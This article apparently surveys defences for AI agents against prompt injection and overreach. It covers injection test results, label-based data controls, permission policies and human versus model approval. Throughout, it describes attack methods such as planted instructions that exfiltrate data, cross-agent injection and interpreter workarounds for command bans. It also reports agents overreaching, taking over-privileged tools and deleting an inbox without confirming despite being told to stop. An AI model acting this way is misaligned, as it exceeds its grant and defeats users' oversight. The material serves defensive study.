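The strongest published evidence for that reply comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times on the versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs tested both products with and without an automatic reviewer (called auto mode in Claude Code).

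| Models | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The estimate of zero successful attacks is less precise than it would be from 720 independent attempts per model, because the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If attacks could succeed in 4% of all such scenarios, a sample of 72 would still have about a one in 20 chance of containing none of them.

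The test also shows little about what auto mode contributed, because the Claude models already resisted all but about one attack in a thousand with every check off. OpenAI's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded by about 69%.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers also used static attacks, which they had tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the comparison. Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploited when it trained the newer Claude models, whereas a real attacker would tune an attack on the current model.

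The comparison with OpenAI has further problems. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the safeguards in each company's own browser extension were not in use, and OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer about a week before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure is for an older version.

Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubted that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. Later that month Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it got harmful code past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader who pointed out that this wasn't classic prompt injection,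 because the model never followed planted instructions. An agent can therefore resist injected text and still be unsafe around hostile files.

Newer tests show mixed results, though models have clearly improved when working with a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first tries, and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. In a similar test in September, with 200 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios. None of the attacks in 110 browser scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 in auto mode.

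A stronger attacker did far better in coding tasks. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each one. It succeeded at least once in 36 of the scenarios against Fable 5.1, even with filters scanning incoming text for injected instructions. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers don't know the exact setup and could be detected on each try.

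A gate against malicious users unexpectedly caused these failures by making the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. When Anthropic's classifier for cyber misuse flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the run without filters, every successful attack occurred when Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to one.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, ranks the developers differently. Its attacks, hidden in long office tasks, succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so the test doesn't establish which is more resistant.

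GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same benchmark is 33.3%. Trajectory Labs measured 19.03% for that model without a reviewer, and OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions gave 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model, so a buyer shouldn't compare rates from different tests.

An injection attack that rarely succeeds can still have many victims, because sending email costs almost nothing. If an injected message works in one inbox out of a thousand, sending it to 100,000 inboxes would compromise about 100.

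### Letting labels decide where data may go

Information-flow control can limit the damage when an attack manipulates the model. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with its sources and the people who may read it. Anything made from that data inherits the labels. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels against a policy to decide whether to allow the call, and the model can't override that decision.

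If the assistant makes a new value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y)$$

Here $R$ is the set of people who may read a value, and $S$ is the set of its sources. Only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result, and the result keeps every source of either input.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the supplier contract and her private negotiating notes, and to send the summary to Alice. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract to send a copy to an outside address. The email policy requires that the recipient be allowed to read the message and that the address come from the owner or the company directory.

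| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Supplier's file | Owner, Alice, Bob |
| Negotiating notes | Owner | Owner, Alice |
| Summary of both | Supplier's file, owner | Owner, Alice |
| Alice's address | Company directory | All staff |
| Planted address | Supplier's file | Owner, Alice, Bob |

The software lets the summary go to Alice. It blocks the planted address, which fails both checks because the outsider isn't allowed to read the summary and the address came from the supplier's file. It would also refuse to send the summary to Bob, who is allowed to read the contract but not the notes. A credential that only grants permission to send mail would allow all three emails.

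The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, building on a two-model design that Willison had proposed. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as labelled values that the planning model doesn't see.
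3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools, and labels the answer.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy.

The planted line in the contract can fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program already specifies a single email to Alice. The labels matter most when the program takes an important detail from untrusted text. If the owner had asked the assistant to write to "the contact named in the contract", an attacker could redirect the email by changing the name, without altering the program, and only the policy check would stop it.

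*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without it. The researchers ran CaMeL with no data policies switched on, so the results measure the effect of fixing the program in advance but don't test the label checks.

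On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, this protection lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and it can't revise the program if the output is surprising. Some requests don't fit the design at all. If the owner says "do whatever Alice asks in her last email", the instructions are in data that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

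The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, an agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the results into a request to a third agent, the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

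SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built, is less restrictive. It labels whole agents, tools and databases, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user about them. It stopped every attack in the benchmarks they used and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, probably because it lets the model plan as it goes. But SEAgent assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy, and its protection is only as good as the labels and rules that people write for it.

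Labels also don't guarantee that the data is accurate. A planted line could make the assistant put the wrong bank account number in Alice's summary, and the policy would allow the summary because she is allowed to read it. If Alice then pays that account, the attack has succeeded without violating the policy.

### Training the model or limiting what it can do

Training a model to resist injection has large practical advantages. The model can still change its plan, the method needs no labels, and it protects people who combine tools that no developer has reviewed together. Progress has also been quick. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Judging by that test alone, adding CaMeL would reduce the number of completed tasks without improving security.

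Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that result as general immunity, since a stronger attacker might have succeeded. Willison objected more broadly in 2025 that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers keep looking for one that works. The best models now stop well over 95% of attacks in several tests, but the attacker that beat Fable 5.1 in 36 of 40 coding scenarios shows that his point still holds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

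The guarantees of a system like CaMeL hold only if the labels are right, the policy covers every tool, and no data loses its label as it passes between agents. But engineers can inspect these conditions and repair them when they fail, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did. By contrast, nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that it will resist every wording of an attack.

The choice should therefore depend on how much damage one successful attack could do. If the assistant only summarises newsletters, trained resistance is probably enough, because a failure means a bad summary. If it can send payroll files to strangers, the developer needs a limit that holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

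The office assistant could use both. It could read and summarise whatever arrives, relying on the model's training, and send a message automatically only if the address comes from the owner or the directory and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message. It would hold any other message as a draft. This would probably add little work for the owner, since routine office mail mostly goes to people the company already knows.

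Phone calls need a different rule because the other person supplies untrusted text and also hears whatever the assistant says. Every call involves these two of the three dangerous kinds of access, so the developer can remove only the third, access to private data. For a call about an unpaid invoice, the assistant should have the invoice number, amount and due date, but no access to the mailbox until the call ends.

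## Permissions: setting what a model may do

Taking away the assistant's mailbox access during an invoice call applies least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. A program with fewer permissions can do less damage when it goes wrong, whatever the cause. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) dates the formal statement of the principle to the 1970s.

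An administrator can usually work out in advance what ordinary software needs. A payroll program, for example, reads the same staff records and writes the same bank file every month, because its code does nothing else. An agent, however, decides what to do as it goes. If the owner asks the office assistant why a customer hasn't paid, the answer could be in the mailbox, the contract or the bank records, and the assistant has to look to find out which. Companies usually deal with this by giving an agent, at setup, every tool its role might need, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*.

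The access an agent needs also depends on its route, as when the assistant could summarise the contract on the owner's machine or upload it to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare plans before anyone grants more access. If $G$ is the access the agent already has and $A(\pi)$ is the access that plan $\pi$ needs, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

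and ask for more only if it finds none. They also suggest granting access in stages. The owner could let the assistant read subject lines, for example, and decide about the rest once it knows what it is looking for.

A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) deals with cases where two sets are each just enough for the task and neither contains the other. For example, an assistant could translate a contract clause either by reading the whole contract on the owner's machine or by sending only that clause to an outside service, and someone has to decide which exposure is worse.

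### Ways to write a policy

Developers can write an agent's limits in several forms, each of which depends on different assumptions.

| Form | What the software checks | Who writes the rule | What must be true for the limit to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allow, ask and deny rules | The tool, and sometimes the command, file path or web domain | Developer, administrator or user | Every call that matches an "allow" rule is acceptable |
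| Conditions on arguments | The values in each call, such as the recipient | A person, or a model working from the user's request | Harmful calls differ from useful ones in a value the rule mentions |
| Permissions derived from a plan | Whether the call falls within the access approved for the plan | Software calculates the access and the user approves it | The service's permission categories are narrow, and its tools work as documented |
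| Permissions on resources | Whether the user has granted the data the call touches | The user, with a mapping from the application's developer | The mapping correctly reports what each call touches |
| Credentials that only narrow | Whether the credential, with all its added restrictions, covers the request | Whoever delegates the task, within their own limits | The original credential was suitable, and every service checks the restrictions |

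Fixed rules are easy to read and give the same answer every time. But a rule that allows the email tool allows every email. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common agent frameworks and found that their default settings limited which tools an agent had but did not authorise each call.

### A small policy for the office assistant

Adding conditions on the arguments makes a fixed rule more precise. The office assistant's owner might start with this:

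| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| read_email | Any message | Allow |
| read_file | The file is in the contracts or payroll folder | Allow |
| send_email | Every recipient is in the company directory | Allow |
| place_call | The number is in the owner's contacts | Ask |
| Any other call | | Deny |

The owner asks the assistant to send Alice a summary of the supplier contract. Alice is in the directory, so the software allows the email.

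Next, a stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the contract to an outside address, and the model tries to follow it. No rule allows that recipient, so the software blocks the call.

The assistant then overreaches, as in the earlier payroll example. A department manager asks for one salary, and the assistant emails her the whole file. The policy allows the email because the manager is in the directory, so she receives everyone's salary.

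A ban on payroll attachments would stop that email, but the assistant could paste the same figures into the message. Data labels that record who may see each salary could catch this. A simpler fix is to replace access to the payroll folder with a tool that returns one employee's salary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the amount of data a tool returns, as well as to the visible tools, the need for each call, its arguments and the access given to other agents.

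### Letting a model write the rules

A person wrote that policy, and another task may need a different one. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow.

In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. Progent uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to compare the two policies. If $A(P)$ now stands for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

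$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any wider policy needs approval. An injected instruction might cause the model to propose one, but the solver will detect that it is wider.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in banking, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The researchers had set Progent to accept every wider policy, as a careless user might, so this result doesn't test the approval step. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% on its own. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would face few interruptions.

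Progent assumes the user's request is honest and reasonably clear. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, such as a web page that persuades the agent to book one permitted hotel instead of another.

### Deriving permissions from a plan

Many online services already divide access into scopes, which are named bundles of operations such as "read calendar events". Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these to calculate what a plan needs:

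1. The agent submits a list of the tool calls it intends to make.
2. Software finds the least costly set of scopes that covers them all.
3. The user allows any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

The second step is an optimisation problem:

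$$\min \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the software selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, $C_i$ is the set of scopes that permit call $i$, and $c_v$ is the number of operations that scope $v$ permits. Suppose one scope covers a whole plan but permits 20 operations, while two narrower scopes, which permit three and five operations, cover it together. The software chooses the narrower pair because its total of eight is lower than 20. It needs this calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one scope.

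Language models are less reliable than the solver at finding the smallest set of permissions needed. On synthetic requests covering ten real applications, commercial models found it 70 to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20 to 34%. The solver also identified six existing connectors that requested more access than they needed.

MiniScope is only as precise as the scopes. Once the owner has granted permission to send mail, it would let the assistant send the contract to the stranger, an action the small policy above blocked. It can catch an injected instruction that needs a new scope, such as an order to delete an email after replying to it, but only if the user notices that the agent is asking to send and delete mail when the task only requires sending.

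### Permissions on parts of a service

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to pieces of data. For example, a user can let an agent read the calendar for June 2026 and nothing else. In the paper's demonstration, AC4A blocked the agent from reading July. It also blocked the agent from adding an event on 29 June, because the agent had only read access. The same permission works when the agent uses a web page, where AC4A hides the parts the agent may not see. A rule on a tool's arguments, by contrast, has to be written separately for each tool that reaches the calendar.

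The application's developer has to supply a function that identifies which data each call touches, and AC4A cannot check this function. It is easy to get wrong. The paper's sample function for a calendar classifies a call by whether its name contains words such as "create" and "update", and treats everything else as reading. A tool called delete_event would therefore need only read permission.

AC4A also makes some simple limits harder to express. To allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define them as a separate resource, whereas a rule on arguments could compare the price with 200. Sharma and Grossman present case studies without attack or error rates, so they show that the design works but not how much harm it prevents.

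### Passing permissions to other agents

An agent that delegates work also has to pass on some of its access. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a scope consists of permitted resources $R$, action types $T$ and classes of data $D$, plus a list $X$ of forbidden combinations of actions. Delegation combines the scopes of the two agents:

$$(R_1 \cap R_2,\; T_1 \cap T_2,\; D_1 \cap D_2,\; X_1 \cup X_2)$$

When one agent delegates a task to another, the receiving agent gets only the permissions that are in both the delegating agent's scope and the scope it requests. It also inherits every prohibition in either scope. Suppose the office assistant can read contracts and payroll, and asks a second agent to review a contract. If the second agent requests contracts and bank records, it gets only the contracts. Permissions apply to whole types of action, so if "send" covers both an email to Alice and a public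 post, allowing one allows the other.

Credentials can carry these limits between companies. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which uses tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add a restriction, which becomes part of the token's signature, so removing it later makes the token invalid. This prevents an agent from widening its access, but someone still has to narrow a token that was too broad at the start.

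Checking each agent separately can miss what several can do together. Parisel describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve another agent's access. If the first agent can also influence the second, for example by sending it messages, the two together could reach data that neither should be able to obtain alone.

### Whether agents choose the lesser tool

An agent may have access to both a narrow tool and a powerful one that would do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind agents would choose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors. An agent failed the test if it used a higher-privilege tool within five turns without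 having tried all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, failed in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one lesser tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Some of those later choices are understandable, since a person might also try something else after two connection errors. The scenarios were simulated, and newer models may do better. But the result shows that agents are likely to take more access than they need after such errors.

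General safety training did not stop models from choosing over-privileged tools. One method cut a Qwen model's harmful behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use to 27.0%. A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), ran the same scenarios on eight models and stated each tool's privilege in its description. This lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. If a task never needs the powerful tool, removing it is safer than relying on the agent not to choose it.

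### Whether users' own rules reduce overreach

Letting users write an agent's permission rules seems sensible because they know what they want it to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

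Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests for approval per person |
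|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model reviewed first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. The difference between the group with rules and the model-review group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

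The rules mostly failed because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "never" rules in other categories also blocked 11 necessary actions.

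The participants had no real money or data at stake, and four categories may have been too coarse for firm rules. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, though the original randomised sample gave a similar result. Standing rules may still be useful, because "never" worked whenever someone used it. For the office assistant, a developer could offer narrower choices, such as "always allow email to Alice, but ask about new recipients", which people may find easier to decide in advance.

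### The interpreter problem

All these policies work best when a call's arguments show what it will do. The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has three tools to read, write and edit files. Each call to them specifies the file, so a rule can check it. But the agent's fourth tool is a shell, which takes any command as a single line of text.

Permission to run a general interpreter is close to permission for everything its environment can reach, because no checker can determine what every possible program will do. If a developer bans commands that contain "rm", the usual instruction for deleting a file, the agent can still delete the file with a line of Python or a saved script. An agent can also get around restrictions unintentionally. A developer may allow the command that runs a project's tests, but that command executes whatever is in the test files, which the agent may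 have just edited.

Narrow tools avoid much of this problem. Instead of giving the office assistant Python for its spreadsheets, the developer could offer tools that total a column, filter rows or draw a chart. Each call would name a file and a column, which a policy can check. But someone has to build every tool, and the assistant can't do an analysis that nobody anticipated.

*Authority Is Not a String* describes a system that recognises some common commands for reading and searching files, and sets a limit on the whole task before the agent sees any text from the project. For other uses of an interpreter, the developer must limit the environment it runs in. If the developer adds narrow tools but leaves an unrestricted interpreter available, the agent may switch to the interpreter the first time a narrow tool returns an error.

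### Permissions that outlast their reason

A permission can be appropriate when the user grants it but no longer appropriate an hour later. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping to least privilege over a permission's lifetime. In an example Sharma and Grossman give from their own system, a user lets an agent change a calendar date so it can edit one event, and the agent later uses the same permission to delete another. MiniScope's session permissions expire when the conversation ends, but any permission the user has marked "always allow" remains.

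Delegation makes existing permissions harder to track. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item asks two others to buy it, giving each a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Permission can also be hard to withdraw. In VERA, a system Zhou and Zhang also describe, a shared agent keeps its access as long as any independent chain of authorisation remains valid, so cancelling one delegation may not end that access.

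Retries can also exceed a limit. If a purchase times out, the order may have gone through anyway. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, which lets the shop recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead change the order or try another shop, so the duplicate goes unrecognised. Until the shop confirms what happened, the system should count the item as possibly bought.

A queued action needs a permission check when it runs as well as when the user approves it. Suppose the owner schedules a call in her cloned voice for Friday, then withdraws her consent on Thursday. If the assistant checked her permission only when it scheduled the call, it will still phone the customer. The calling software should check again before it dials. If the assistant has already handed the call to an outside phone service, revoking the assistant's credential won't cancel it, and the developer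 has to ask that service to stop it.

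## Approval by people and by models

An "ask" rule, the kind most people chose in Yan's study, requires someone to approve or refuse each action as it comes up. Until recently the user nearly always did this, but coding agents now send many of these requests to a second model.

### The case for asking the user

The argument for asking the user runs as follows:

1. The user reads each request.
2. The user understands what the action would do.
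3. The user can refuse, and a refusal stops the action.
4. The user will therefore stop actions they don't want.

The user also knows things that no other reviewer does. Only the office assistant's owner can say for certain which Alice she meant.

Usage data from Claude Code casts doubt on whether people read permission requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of them. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. If one request in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users accepted only 61% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, but they suggest that users think harder about plans than about single commands.

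Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these users had a broad rule. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, mention a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with its checks off.

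These habits contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had auto-approved the agent's actions, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information.

Some users who stop approving each action still supervise the agent. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a programmer who is watching the screen, but it may come too late to stop an action that takes a second.

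Someone can read a request carefully and still not understand what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and compiles a program again. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so the same prompt can appear before it deletes a temporary folder in one project and the source code with its entire history in another.

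A request can also be harmful because of something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

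A person's refusal stops an action only if software is holding that action back. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. No software enforced that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming. It did not stop when she told it to.

### How many dangerous actions people stop

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided.

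The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the model allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about 83% even early in a session.

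The exact figures may well differ elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was studying its own product. The planted command probably had little to do with the tester's task, so a model that compares each action with the user's request would catch it more easily. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in these sessions.

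People did much better in two smaller studies:

| Study | Reviewers | What the prompt showed | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | The command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | The user's restriction, the exact action and its consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
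| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it probably matters that the smaller studies described actions in ordinary language and included harmful requests often enough to keep people alert. In Yan's study, people were much better at refusing some actions than others. Of the 34 who decided on every action themselves, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

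### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode is now the usual setting for Claude Code. By November 2026 interactive sessions started in it on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's account of the design describes several layers:

1. A classifier scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files. If something looks like a planted instruction, the classifier adds a warning before the agent receives the text.
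2. When the agent proposes an action, software allows it at once if it only reads or searches, if it edits a file inside the project, or if it matches a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let any Python program run.
3. A fast filter gives each remaining action a one-word verdict, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. The reviewing model takes a second, slower look at whatever the filter flagged and reasons about it before deciding.
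5. A refusal goes back to the agent, and repeated refusals return control to the user, or end the run if the agent is working unattended.

The reviewing model has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending secrets to an outside service. To carry out one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

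The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the reviewer to allow a deletion by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it or that the file definitely belonged to the user. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when Anthropic included both the explanations and the results. It had the fewest misses when Anthropic removed the user's messages too, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

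The reviewer sometimes can't identify what an action affects. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the job belongs to the user or a colleague, or whether the agent made up the name.

### Error rates when danger is rare

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the false-negative rate from 52 real cases of overreach.

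| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review only receives actions the filter has flagged. It can release them but can't catch anything the filter missed, so adding it lowers the false-positive rate but can increase the number of misses. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

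In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The practical meaning of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The last row of this table assumes a person who performs like the testers.

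| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Filter followed by slower review | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |

If $d$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ the false-negative rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of blocked actions that really were dangerous is

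$$\frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m)+(1-d)f}$$

With $d = 0.001$, $m = 0.17$ and $f = 0.004$, this comes to about 17%. About five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250. This would be intolerable if each block interrupted the user, but the agent can usually find another route by itself.

If the filter were used alone, only one in 92 of its blocks would be correct. It would stop one more dangerous action than the full system but would also raise about 800 more false alarms.

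Given these numbers, it may be better to have people review only the actions that the model blocks. A reviewer would meet a dangerous action about once in every thousand if they checked all 10,000, but one in six if they checked only the 48 or so that the model blocked, which is much closer to the conditions in which people did well. Auto mode mostly doesn't work this way, because it sends refusals to the agent first.

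The remaining 1.7 dangerous actions are a serious problem at scale. A company whose agents propose a million actions at these rates would let through about 170 dangerous ones.

Anthropic has improved the reviewer since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo tested it again on both the shared attacks and others it had withheld, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure overstates the improvement because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks. On the withheld attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

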